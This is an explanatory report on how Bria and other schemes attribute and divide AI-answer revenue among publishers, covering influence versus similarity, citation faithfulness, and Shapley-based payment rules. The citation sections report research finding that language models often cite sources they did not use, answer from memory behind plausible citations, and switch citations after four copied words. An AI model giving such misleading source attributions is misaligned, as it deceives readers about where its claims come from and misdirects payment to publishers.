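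Bria calls the vector irreversible, meaning that nobody can reconstruct the picture from it. That is plausible, because a vector can leave out most of a picture's detail. But it must keep enough information to find similar works, and some of that information could be sensitive. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs text from embeddings that many people had assumed were safe to share. This doesn't show that Bria's image vectors are reversible, but it is a good reason to test them before relying on Bria's claim.

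This system also relies on customers to report what they generate. Bria's *Terms of Service* forbid them to disable or tamper with the reporting software, and NVIDIA describes attribution as compulsory even for customers who train a Bria model further on their own pictures. Customers can't easily check the result, though. The reply from Bria's service confirms that it has accepted a picture but doesn't include the attribution, which the service calculates later.

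### Similarity and cause

Bria says its software measures which training pictures "influenced" a new one, but the steps it describes measure similarity instead. If a model trained on a hundred nearly identical pictures of the Eiffel Tower, each by a different photographer, generates another, the new picture will resemble all of them. But it would probably look the same if any one of them had been left out of the training data. A picture can also influence a model without resembling the result, for instance by helping it learn how shadows fall.

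Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much any single item in a training set affects a generated picture. They studied diffusion models, a common type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. An "item" could be one image, all the images of one person, or all the work of one artist. For each generated picture, they looked for the largest change that removing any one item would cause:

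counterfactual radius = the largest distance(*y*, *yᵢ*) over all items *i*

Here *y* is the picture from the full model, and *yᵢ* is the picture the model would have made from the same prompt and noise if it had been trained without item *i*. A radius near zero means no single item made much difference to the picture.

Retraining a model once for every item would take far too much computation. Dai and Gifford instead built each model as an ensemble, a group of smaller models whose outputs they averaged, and trained each small model on a different part of the data. They could then remove an item by switching off every small model trained on it. For example, with four small models and six items, each item could go to a different pair of models. If the first item went to models 1 and 2, switching off those two would remove it completely, while models 3 and 4 would still cover the other five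 items.

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The radius tended to be smaller for ensembles trained on more images, whether the researchers compared images by pixels or by meaning. The relationship roughly followed an inverse power law, which explained 85% of the variation for pixels and 59% for meaning.

They also ruled out two simple explanations. To check that the ensemble design hadn't produced the effect, they trained 1,282 ordinary models, all but two of them with a single image left out of the training set. The radius still shrank when the training set grew from 256 images to 1,024. Removing one image from a larger set also removes a smaller fraction of it, so in another test they kept the fraction constant, and the radius still shrank.

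Dai and Gifford ran the test most relevant to Bria, which checked attribution by similarity. They attributed each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image or all of its artist's work, and generated the picture again. If the new picture was still most similar to the removed work, the attribution had been wrong. False attributions became more common as training sets grew. In one example, a model trained on 50,000 artworks made a picture whose closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. The picture hardly changed when they removed everything by Jones. A system that paid for the closest match would have paid Jones for a picture that didn't depend on his work.

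Dai and Gifford used simple similarity measures and did not test Bria's software, which compares more features and can credit several works at once. They removed one item at a time, and they say their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups. Bria has more than 30 data partners, and removing one partner's entire library might well change a picture even if removing any single photograph would not. Models occasionally produce near-copies of a training image, and attributing those to one work can be correct.

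It is also unclear how far the result applies to text. Dai and Gifford suspect that the effect comes from repetition in the training data, in which case it should appear in other kinds of models. Newspapers do repeat one another, but MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the question as still open for language models.

Payment by similarity could still be reasonable. Yair Adato, Bria's chief executive, compares the system to a music service that pays artists each time someone plays their songs. Such a service doesn't try to find out which song persuaded a listener to subscribe. Bria and image owners could likewise agree to base payment on resemblance, without proof that an image influenced the output, because resemblance can be measured quickly and with the same result every time.

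I think this is a good defense of the payment rule, but a poor defense of the word "influence".

The comparison with music is also imperfect because both sides can count plays, while resemblance depends on how Bria's software defines it and where Bria sets the threshold. Suppliers would need to see those rules to know whether they were getting what they had agreed to. They might also be tempted to study popular outputs and submit lookalikes.

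Other researchers are trying to trace influence without relying on resemblance. Adobe Research's *TokenTrace* (CVPR 2026) describes a method that attaches faint watermarks to visual concepts during training and then checks generated pictures for them.

### What Bria says about text

Bria says it analyzes text by "meaning, structure, style, and factual contribution", and records a vector for each output, as it does for images. It tells Alliance members that it tracks their contribution "at the claim level". For the bank's answer about the new rule on reporting cyberattacks, Bria would presumably split the answer into statements, such as the effective date and each exemption, and decide which articles contributed to each statement. Bria has not published how it does this. Both patent documents concern visual content, and the attribution service in its developer documentation accepts only images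 and video. Bria may have built text attribution directly into Exchange, in which case customers wouldn't need a separate service.

Bria is also inconsistent about what it pays for. Its page on text partnerships ties pay to "measured influence". Its overview for Alliance members ties pay to how each article contributes to an answer, but later says pay depends entirely on "how often your content is cited".

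These rules could produce very different payments. Suppose the publishers' half of the revenue from the bank's answer is $1. The answer cites the national business daily seven times for small facts, the legal magazine twice for the list of exemptions, and the regional paper once. If Bria counts citations, the daily earns 70 cents, the magazine 20 cents and the regional paper 10 cents. But the compliance officer may have needed the exemptions most. If the software assigned 60% of the influence to the magazine, 30% to the daily and 10% to the regional paper, the magazine would earn 60 cents and the daily 30 cents.

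The overview also says publishers earn more when AI systems rely on their work to make answers "defensible", which may be a third standard. Under that standard, an article that confirmed a draft would count even if it didn't influence the wording. Bria may combine all three standards in one formula, but publishers can't tell from its public descriptions.

### Why retrieval makes the problem easier

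Retrieval narrows the possible sources of an answer from everything a model was trained on to a few known passages. In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), Hardinges and Bejan argue that this makes AI systems much better suited to attribution.

The operator can also test a passage's influence by removing it, without retraining the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a piece of text as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model writes. If the bank's assistant answers again without the legal magazine's passages and the exemptions disappear, those passages influenced the original answer.

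Removing passages one at a time, known as leave-one-out scoring, can miss an article's effect when another article contains the same fact. The operator could try all 32 combinations of five passages, but 50 sentences have more than a quadrillion. ContextCite, a method explained in *SelfCite* (2025), tries a random sample of combinations instead. It removes different sets of sentences, measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer each time, and uses the results to estimate a score for each sentence.

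Each trial requires another run of the model. If the bank asked 10,000 questions a month and tested five passages for each, it would need 50,000 extra runs a month, a large cost for answers that might earn publishers only cents apiece. Bria would also need access to the model that wrote the answer, which may belong to the customer. It could test only a sample of answers, or use a method that takes less computing, such as comparing each claim with the passages, though that would measure similarity again.

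Removal tests are also less reliable for facts the model learned in training. For example, the model may give the same founding date for a company with or without the article. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with a model's training data, an answer from memory can look exactly like an answer from the document.

### Do citations show which sources a model used?

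Counting citations would be the simplest way to pay publishers, but it could credit sources the model didn't use, because a citation can be correct without having shaped the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model answering that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may have read this in the document it cites, or it may have already known it and then looked for a document that agreed. The paper calls a citation "faithful" only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause it. In its experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

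More recent experiments found lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and had it answer questions with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead.

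The baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of statements on one set of questions, and for 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% on three others. The set with the lowest figure used web pages, and the other three used Wikipedia. Three versions of the model trained further to search for correct answers did about as badly, which suggests that a model can get better at finding answers without getting better at citing sources.

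Khan and Bhuyan also showed that such tests can easily exaggerate. In one version, they added the words to a passage the model had already cited for a different sentence, and the model cited that passage again 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, it had cited the passage every time. Wallat and colleagues did not run this kind of control and used a different model, so their 57% isn't directly comparable with the newer figures.

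The four-word test is also imperfect, because the added words make the altered passage look somewhat more relevant. A change in citation therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model disregarded what the passages mean. The result is still worrying for payment, because if four copied words can redirect a citation, a publisher might earn more by phrasing its articles to match likely answers.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where a fact came from. They changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, and then asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that gave the original had answered from memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate depended on how far they moved the dates. For the largest model, it rose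 from 8.5% for shifts of 2 to 5 years to 17.6% for shifts of 120 to 200 years.

So the models usually did use the passages, which is encouraging for publishers. But readers couldn't tell from the citations which claims came from memory instead. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation, about the same share as for other claims.

Abbas and colleagues tested standard software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from a model's memory. This could be a problem for Bria if its claim-level tracking relies on the same kind of check. Removing passages one at a time worked only slightly better, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. These methods don't quite measure where an answer came from,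 since a passage can make an answer more likely without being its source.

The best method compared the model's confidence in the disputed number with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, which is still too inaccurate for flagging individual citations. It also requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which the leading commercial models don't provide.

Abbas and colleagues tested models with at most about 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and mostly used questions about Wikipedia. Within one family of models, the larger ones tended to rely on memory more. There is some evidence of a similar problem in a much stronger model. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test of answers to scientific questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.756 for relevance but only 0.417 for how well its cited sources supported its answers. The 0.417 score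 measures support, so it can't be compared directly with the rates from the other experiments. When the search results were poor, GPT-5.5 answered mostly from what it had learned in training.

This problem should affect fresh news less than Wikipedia. The bank's model finished training before the regulator issued the new rule, so it can't have learned the effective date. In one of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 13.2% of claims came from memory when the model could produce the fact without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Publishers' archives are more affected than fresh news because a model may have learned the same facts in training.

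Random citation errors also matter less for payment. A publisher that loses credit for one answer may gain it for another, and the differences could mostly cancel out over thousands of answers. Systematic errors would not cancel out. For instance, if the software gave more credit to articles with clear, quotable sentences, the paper that did the original reporting might earn too little and one that summarized it well might earn too much.

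### Has anyone tested Bria's text attribution?

No outside evaluation of Bria's text attribution appears to exist, and Bria hasn't published accuracy figures for it. The outside reviews of Bria cover one of its image models. AIAL (2026), a research group in Ireland, graded the public summary of that model's training data, and the European Open Source AI Index found no research paper on the model.

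A useful test wouldn't be difficult to design. Bria could put articles with deliberately altered facts into a private test collection, ask questions about them, and check whether its software credits the article whose false fact appears in the answer. The test could also include pairs of articles that contain the same fact, and facts the model can state without the articles. The Alliance could ask for one test on behalf of all its members, as it could with an audit of payments.

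## How can payment for one answer be divided among several publishers?

Bria has not published its rule for dividing the money from a text answer. Any such rule has to cover cases where several articles contain the same fact, which are common in news. Bria could pay every publisher that reported the fact, pay whichever published it first, or pay mainly for facts that no other publisher had. Researchers have tested versions of these rules, and the resulting payments differ enough that publishers should ask which one Bria uses.

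### Leave-one-out scoring

Suppose the bank's assistant makes two equally important points about the new rule on reporting cyberattacks: the date it takes effect and the exemption for small banks. The search software fetched one article each from the business daily, the regional paper and the legal magazine. A language model then scored how well each article supports each point, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The scores here are invented:

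| Article | Effective date | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Business daily | 0.9 | 0 |
| Regional paper | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Legal magazine | 0 | 0.9 |

The answer needs only one good source for each of its two points, so the value of a group of articles is the average of its best score on each point. All three articles together are worth 0.9.

Leave-one-out scoring, the removal test from the previous section, credits each source with the value that disappears without it:

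leave-one-out score of *i* = *v*(all sources) − *v*(all sources except *i*)

Here *v* is the value of a group. Without the daily, the regional paper still supports the date at 0.9, so the value doesn't change and the daily scores 0. The regional paper also scores 0, because the daily supports the date and the magazine supports the exemption better than the regional paper does. Without the magazine, the best support for the exemption falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the value drops to 0.6 and the magazine scores 0.3.

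The daily and the regional paper earn nothing because either one can supply the date without the other. The three scores also add up to only 0.3, a third of what the articles are worth together. If Bria scaled them up to pay out the full amount, the magazine would get all of it, even though the answer would have no source for the date without the other two. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that a platform that trusted such scores and dropped both duplicate sources would lose the information it had valued at zero.

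### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem. It starts with no articles, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the value it adds on arrival. Because the result depends on the order, it takes the average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*i* and the sources before it) − *v*(the sources before it)]

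Three articles can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Daily adds | Regional paper adds | Magazine adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, regional, magazine | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Daily, magazine, regional | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Regional, daily, magazine | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Regional, magazine, daily | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Magazine, daily, regional | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Magazine, regional, daily | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
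| **Average** | **0.225** | **0.30** | **0.375** |

In the top row, the daily comes first and adds 0.45, because it supports the date at 0.9 and the date counts for half. The regional paper then adds 0.15 for partly supporting the exemption, and the magazine adds 0.30 by raising support for the exemption from 0.3 to 0.9.

The averages add up to 0.9, the full value of the answer. The daily's share is 25%, the regional paper's 33.3% and the magazine's 41.7%. If the publishers' half of the revenue from this answer were $1, the daily would earn about 25 cents, the regional paper 33 cents and the magazine 42 cents.

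The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to the full value.
- Two sources that would add the same amount to any group receive the same payment.
- A source that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- If the value is the sum of separate parts, each source's payment is the sum of its payments for those parts.

These are reasonable conditions, but they don't cover everything people might mean by fairness. For example, the Shapley value doesn't account for what a document cost to produce, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge. A newspaper that spent months on an investigation earns no more than one that summarized a press release if their articles add the same amount to an answer.

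Simpler rules can give very different results. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested two of them on summaries of Amazon product reviews, using two questions about each of 24 products and eight reviews per question. Splitting the value equally among the reviews missed the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and splitting it by relevance to the question missed by more than 30%. The first figure is so high partly because each error is a percentage of the review's Shapley value. A review that deserves 2% of the money but gets an equal eighth, or 12.5%, is off by 525%. Still, an equal split overpays sources that add little.

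### MaxShapley

Calculating exact Shapley values usually takes a lot of computation, because a model has to write and grade a new answer for every possible group of sources. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes a method that needs much less computation and values sources in the same way as the example above.

A language model first splits the finished answer into key points and scores each source against each point. The rest is arithmetic. Because the value is a sum over points, the software can divide each point separately and add up the results. For each point, it sorts the scores and divides every slice of support equally among the sources that reach it:

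- **Effective date:** The daily and the regional paper both reach 0.9, so each gets 0.45.
- **Exemption:** The regional paper and the magazine both reach 0.3, so each gets 0.15. Only the magazine covers the slice from 0.3 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.6, for a total of 0.75.

Each point has a weight of 0.5. The daily therefore gets 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, the regional paper 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.30, and the magazine 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. These shares are the same as in the table of orders.

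Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public collections, with six possible sources for each question. Two people had labeled the relevant sources. The researchers used the Jaccard index to compare MaxShapley's top sources with the labeled ones. This index is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either. On one collection, MuSiQue, MaxShapley scored 0.88 out of 1 with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano model. It processed 5.4% as much text as the full Shapley calculation. KernelSHAP, the strongest of the other approximations they tested, processed about 15 times as much text as MaxShapley to reach similar accuracy.

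These results are good, but they mostly show that MaxShapley can pick out the relevant sources. Payment also requires the right share for each source, and an index of 0.88 doesn't establish that a publisher should get 33% rather than 25%. MaxShapley's ranking of sources matched the full calculation's strongly on two collections and moderately on the third, which used messier web passages. The full calculation is also imperfect. In one case, the model that graded answers gave 0.3 to one answer and 1.0 to another that meant the same thing.

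The order of the sources also affected the scores. In a test of 30 questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Jaccard index was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first. Patel and colleagues shuffled the sources to deal with this, and any company that pays publishers based on such scores should do the same.

MaxShapley measures how much each article supports the answer, so a publisher would earn money for an article that confirms a date even if the model could have given the date without it. That might suit Bria's customers, who are paying largely for evidence.

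Such customers may also value a second source that confirms the first. Standard MaxShapley splits the same money between the two sources, but Patel and colleagues describe a version in which corroboration increases the total value. If each additional source for a point were worth half as much as the first, the regional paper's share in the example would rise to 37.5% and the magazine's would fall to 34.4%, making the regional paper the best paid of the three. Patel and colleagues warn that this works only if the sources are independent, which rules out two papers that printed the same wire story.

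### Who else reported the same fact?

MaxShapley compares only the articles that the search fetched for an answer. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) argue that payment should also take account of everyone else who reported the same facts. Their data came from a working prototype. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which runs a marketplace for publishers' content.

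In their system, a language model breaks each article into short statements. Some are facts about events, such as a vote or an attack, and others are comments, which include opinions, reactions and context. Software merges statements that mean the same thing into a single index entry, which lists every publisher that carried the statement and when. The model then writes its answer from these entries and cites them, so finding out whom to pay takes only a lookup. Merging duplicates also cut the text in the model's prompts by 54%, which would offset some of the cost of building the index.

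Mobius and colleagues compared three ways to divide the money:

- **Equal division:** Everyone who carried a statement gets the same share of its value.
- **First publication:** Whoever published a statement first gets its full value.
- **Indispensability:** An answer with any statement missing counts as worthless. Publishers arrive in random order, and the one that completes the answer gets the credit, averaged over many orders.

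All three are Shapley values. Each can be derived by having a reader go through the publishers one at a time and credit each for whatever is new. If the order is random and every statement is worth the same, the result is equal division. If the reader follows the order of publication, the first publisher gets everything. If the order is random but only a complete answer is worth anything, the result is indispensability. So even if Bria announced that it used Shapley values, publishers wouldn't know whether a scoop would earn them more than a rewrite.

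The researchers applied the rules to questions that people had asked a major search engine about the war between the United States and Iran during one hour on June 28, 2026. They obtained 1,974 cited answers, with about 11 cited statements each. They calculated the payments for each answer twice, once using only the articles fetched for that question and once using the articles fetched for all the questions, which came from 1,375 publishers. They also tracked the share going to 137 established outlets, mainly national newspapers, wire services and broadcasters that do a lot of original reporting.

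| | Articles fetched for one answer | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements with only one publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |
| Average number of publishers per cited statement | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Established outlets' share under equal division | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Established outlets' share under first publication | 53.4–54.1% | 46.3–49.6% |

Most statements looked unique within a single answer, so the rules gave similar results. The choice of rule mattered only when the software could compare the whole collection. The first-publication rule then moved between 4 and 8 percentage points of the money to established outlets, depending on how incomplete publication times were handled.

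Paying by indispensability gave established outlets almost the same total share, 49.6%, but the money went to different outlets. Switching between payment by indispensability and payment by first publication would move about a third of all the money between publishers.

Paying whoever published first also concentrated the money. The top 50 publishers received 68.5% of it, up from 50.1% under equal division, and more than a third of the publishers whose articles contained a cited statement received nothing. A marketplace that pays so many of its contributors nothing may have trouble keeping them. Equal division, however, gave established outlets a larger share of the money for comments (47.7%) than for facts (38.0%). It split the payment for each cited fact among an average of 35 publishers, compared with fewer than 6 for each comment, which diluted the payment for reporters' work far more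 than for columnists'.

Dividing payment by first publication requires reliable publication times, and the records were poor. Only a third of the established outlets' articles had an exact publication time. One specialized information site rose from 95th place under equal division to 4th under first publication, probably because its recorded times were misleadingly early. The established outlets' gain went entirely to American ones, while those elsewhere lost slightly. Mobius and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the records had gaps and the collection was gathered through a US-facing product. Even accurate times would identify only the first outlet to publish, which isn't always the one that did the reporting.

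A war covered worldwide is also an extreme case. Far fewer outlets report on a county court, so local papers would probably face less duplication. The finding that copying is hard to detect within a handful of fetched articles should still apply to them.

### What the rules mean for a scoop

Suppose a county paper reports that prosecutors have charged a local executive with fraud, and nine websites rewrite the story within hours. Months later, a bank's assistant checks the executive's background. Its answer contains two equally weighted facts: the charge, which all ten outlets reported, and the executive's earlier role at a failed company, which only a trade magazine reported. If all the publishers have signed up and their half of the revenue is $1, the rules divide it like this:

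| Rule | County paper | Each rewriting site | Trade magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 5 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| First publication | 50 cents | 0 | 50 cents |
| Indispensability | 0.9 cents | 0.9 cents | 90.9 cents |

Under equal division, the nine rewriting sites collect a total of 45 cents for someone else's reporting. The county paper gets even less under indispensability. The magazine completes the answer in all orders except the one in 11 where it comes first, so it gets ten elevenths of the money and the other ten outlets share the rest. If nobody had rewritten the story, the county paper would have earned 50 cents under every rule.

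Paying only the first publisher is best for a local paper with a scoop. A paper that covers the same council meetings as a faster competitor would do worse, because it would earn nothing for coming second. A compromise could give half of each fact's value to the first publisher and divide the rest equally. The county paper would then earn 27.5 cents and each rewriting site 2.5 cents. Mobius and colleagues' framework allows such mixtures, although they didn't test any.

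These figures assume that the software has access to all ten versions of the story. If the search fetched only one of the rewrites and the magazine's article, and Bria compared only those two, the rewriting site would earn 50 cents under any of the three rules and the county paper would earn nothing.

### What Bria's collection can show

Bria says it measures each source's contribution as text is generated. If it compares only the articles fetched for each answer, most facts will probably seem to appear in only one article, as they did in Mobius and colleagues' test, and a site that rewrote another publisher's story will often get the credit. Bria could avoid some of these errors by indexing its whole licensed collection in advance, which would show where participating publishers' articles overlap.

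But even a complete index of articles from publishers who opted in can't show whether someone else reported a fact first. If the county paper hasn't signed and a site that rewrites other outlets' stories has, the site could look like the original source and be paid as one. To check who reported a fact first, Bria would need information about articles it hasn't licensed, and it promises that no scraped data enters its system. Public headlines and publication times might settle some cases, but many facts never appear in a headline.

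Ignoring outsiders is easier to defend under the other two rules, because Bria can't supply articles it has no license for. If only one participating publisher has a fact, that publisher is indispensable to the product, even if 30 websites carry it. Ignoring outsiders would also give early participants an advantage, since they would share each fact with fewer competitors until others signed up.

### Copying and splitting

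When a score determines pay, publishers have a reason to raise the score without improving their journalism. The simplest way is to submit copies of the same data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each receive half of the Shapley payment. If one seller lists its data twice, its share rises to two thirds, although buyers gain nothing.

The same thing could happen in the bank's answer if the business daily republished its article on a sister site and the search fetched both versions. Three articles would then share the credit for the effective date. Under MaxShapley, the daily's total share would rise from 25% to 33.3%, and the regional paper's would fall from 33.3% to 25%.

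An experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the effect with real data. Two parties supplied images of handwritten digits to train a model, and one of them entered copies of its images under extra identities. With each copy, the copying party's combined Shapley payment rose and the other party's fell.

One defense is to group near-identical items and pay each group once. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, tested this on artificial training data. Under ordinary Shapley values, participants who submitted copies or near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest amount. With grouping, they earned 0.96 times that amount. It is difficult to choose how similar items must be to share a group. For news, a loose standard could group two newspapers' independent reports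 of the same event, while a strict one would miss a careful rewrite.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) instead adjusts the Shapley formula so that copying brings no gain, but the adjusted payments may add up to less than the full value. If Bria used such a formula, it would need a rule for allocating the remainder, because it has promised publishers a fixed half of the revenue.

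Splitting data between accounts is harder to detect because the pieces don't resemble each other. Burnat and Davidson describe two providers whose data is valuable only in combination, so each earns half the payment. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, and all three pieces are necessary, each account earns a third and that provider's total rises to two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no system can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent this kind of gain.

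If Bria treated each article as a separate contributor, a publisher with two necessary facts could gain under indispensability by putting them in separate articles. It would gain nothing by doing so under MaxShapley, because that method pays for each point separately.

Bria signs a contract with every publisher, so it should know who owns which articles. It can total the credit by owner, which makes false names much less useful. It would still have to decide how to treat newspaper chains. If one company owned the nine rewriting sites in the earlier example, equal division would pay that company 45 cents if Bria counted the sites as nine publishers and 25 cents if it counted them as one. Printing a story in nine papers is normal business for a chain, so the contract should specify how Bria counts them.

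### Writing for the software

Publishers can also tailor their articles to the systems that find and cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) warns that this could shift publishers' effort from improving their content to chasing citations, and proposes rewarding content that the platform can verify. Evidence that the practice works is mixed. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that a recent benchmark found most of the methods ineffective or harmful, while ordinary search engine optimization still worked. But in the previous section's experiment, four copied words were sometimes enough to redirect a citation, which suggests that more targeted methods may do better.

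How Bria shares the credit could make this behavior better or worse. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models publishers that alter their articles to win credit but are penalized for straying from what they meant to write. When all the credit went to the article closest to the answer, some cases had no stable outcome because some publisher could always gain by changing its article again. Sharing the credit more gradually usually led to a stable outcome in the paper's simulations, but stability didn't always leave readers and publishers better off. The model also reduces an article to a list of numbers, so it is only a rough guide to newsrooms.

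Publishers could game each of Mobius and colleagues' three rules. Equal division rewards rewriting popular stories. First publication rewards thin early posts and false timestamps. Indispensability rewards facts that software can't match with any other publisher's, and Mobius and colleagues warn that a publisher could prevent a match by using unusual wording. None of the rules depends on whether a statement is true, so an invented detail that no other outlet repeated would look both original and indispensable.

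*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI developers can lower the payments that attribution assigns to people whose work is in the training data, while still benefiting from that work. Bria has less reason to do this with publishers because it owes them half of the revenue however that half is divided. It would have more reason if free material, such as government documents, could be given part of the credit and Bria kept the corresponding money.

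Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that gaming is difficult in practice because AI companies keep their search and ranking methods secret. But publishers can't check their pay if everything is secret, and Mobius and colleagues consider such checks essential to a working market. Bria could keep its search software private while publishing the rule that divides the money. It could also show each publisher the facts credited to it, the other publishers credited with the same facts, and the recorded publication times. A county paper could then object if a site that rewrote the paper's scoop had received credit for it.

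## How do other schemes pay publishers, and what have they paid?

A guide from Prebid, an organization known for open-source advertising software, describes four ways AI companies can pay publishers, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). An AI company can pay each time its crawler (a program that collects web pages) fetches a page, pay each time it uses a page, share its revenue, or negotiate a contract directly with the publisher.

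The Bria agreement is a revenue share, as is the license from ProRata, which runs an AI answer engine and also recruits publishers through the Alliance. Factiva pays royalties when companies' AI systems use news from its database. The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit, charges AI companies one fee for its whole collection. Cloudflare and Amazon, which run networks that deliver web pages, let sites on those networks charge crawlers. Google and Microsoft are testing payments based on use.

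| Scheme | Who contracts with whom | Use covered | How the price is set | How the money is divided | What publishers can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bria | Each publisher with Bria, on the Alliance's template | Retrieval for businesses' AI systems | Bria charges customers by use and pays out half | Bria's attribution software | Bria's reports on their own articles |
| ProRata | Each publisher with ProRata, on the Alliance's template | Answers on Gist.AI and other sites | Half of answer-engine revenue | ProRata's attribution software | Unclear |
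| Factiva | Each publisher with Dow Jones | Companies' AI systems | Royalties, at unclear rates | Unclear | Unclear |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Publishers with the Collective, which licenses AI companies | AI answers, so far only Yahoo's | One fee that depends on the AI company's revenue | Type of use, and whether the answer credits the publisher | The Collective promises clear rules |
| Google's pilot | Each publisher with Google | Contributions to Google's AI answers | Google decides | Google's own assessment | A monthly total |
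| Microsoft's marketplace | Publishers through Microsoft | AI answers | By use, still in testing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cloudflare and Amazon, per crawl | Sites charge crawlers through the network | Each fetch, whatever happens next | The site sets a price | Each site earns its own fees | Their own server logs |
| Cloudflare, per use | Publishers and AI companies through Cloudflare | Uses that AI companies report | Unclear | By reported use | Cloudflare's reports |
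| Direct deals | Publisher with AI company | Whatever they negotiate | Negotiation, sometimes a flat fee | The publisher keeps the whole fee | Whatever the contract allows |

Payments that follow value more closely are harder for publishers to check. Publishers can see each fetch of a page in their own site's logs, but a fetch doesn't show whether the page helped anyone. Payment for a page's contribution to an answer is closer to what publishers want, but only the company that runs the AI system can see that contribution.

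### ProRata and Factiva

ProRata's license is the closest match to Bria's. The Alliance offers both as final texts that each publisher signs separately, and both give publishers half of the revenue, which each company's own software divides among them. ProRata's Gist.AI answers questions from the public, and ProRata also supplies the engine to other sites and sells ads that appear in AI search results. Its income therefore depends partly on attracting an audience, while Bria's depends on what businesses will pay for answers they can defend.

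ProRata's terms also define revenue more clearly than Bria's. The News/Media Alliance says ProRata pays half of all revenues "stemming from its Answer Engine", whether on ProRata's site or elsewhere. Bria promises half of revenues "for use of their content", which might exclude what customers pay for its scores and logs. ProRata's wording makes such a deduction harder, although it's not entirely clear whether all advertising income counts.

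Five publishers took part in the June 2026 rollout of an updated search bar and ad format, according to MediaPost's *5 Publishers Strengthen 'Q&A Economy' With Answer Engine, Ads* (2026). The product, apparently ProRata's Gist Answers, is white-label, so a publisher can put it on its own site. No figures for ProRata's payments to publishers seem to be public.

Factiva is a closer competitor for Bria's customers. About 5,000 publishers had opted in to its AI licensing by early 2026. Factiva sold news to businesses before it added AI rights, so a publisher that joins gets access to existing customers, while Bria has to find new ones. But Factiva's owner, News Corp, competes with many of the publishers it pays. No reliable total for Factiva's AI royalties seems to be public.

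### The Internet Licensing Collective

The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, launched on November 12, 2026. Its earlier name came from Really Simple Licensing, a standard format for telling AI companies how they may use a web page and what that use costs.

Yahoo, the first licensee, pays one fee for a blanket license that gives its AI search engine, Scout, access to the whole collection. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the Collective, would not say how much Yahoo pays (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The fee depends on revenue, and Leeds appears to mean that the percentage rises as a product grows. For example, if the rate were 2% for a product earning $10 million a year and 5% for one earning $100 million (invented rates), the fee would rise from $200,000 to $5 million as the product grew. Leeds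 argues that this makes room for new companies as well as established ones.

An AI company that pays a blanket fee has no financial reason to limit its use of licensed articles, whereas a Bria customer saves money by sending Bria fewer questions. But under a blanket fee, more use doesn't automatically bring publishers more money. If Scout used twice as many articles without earning more, the average payment per use would halve.

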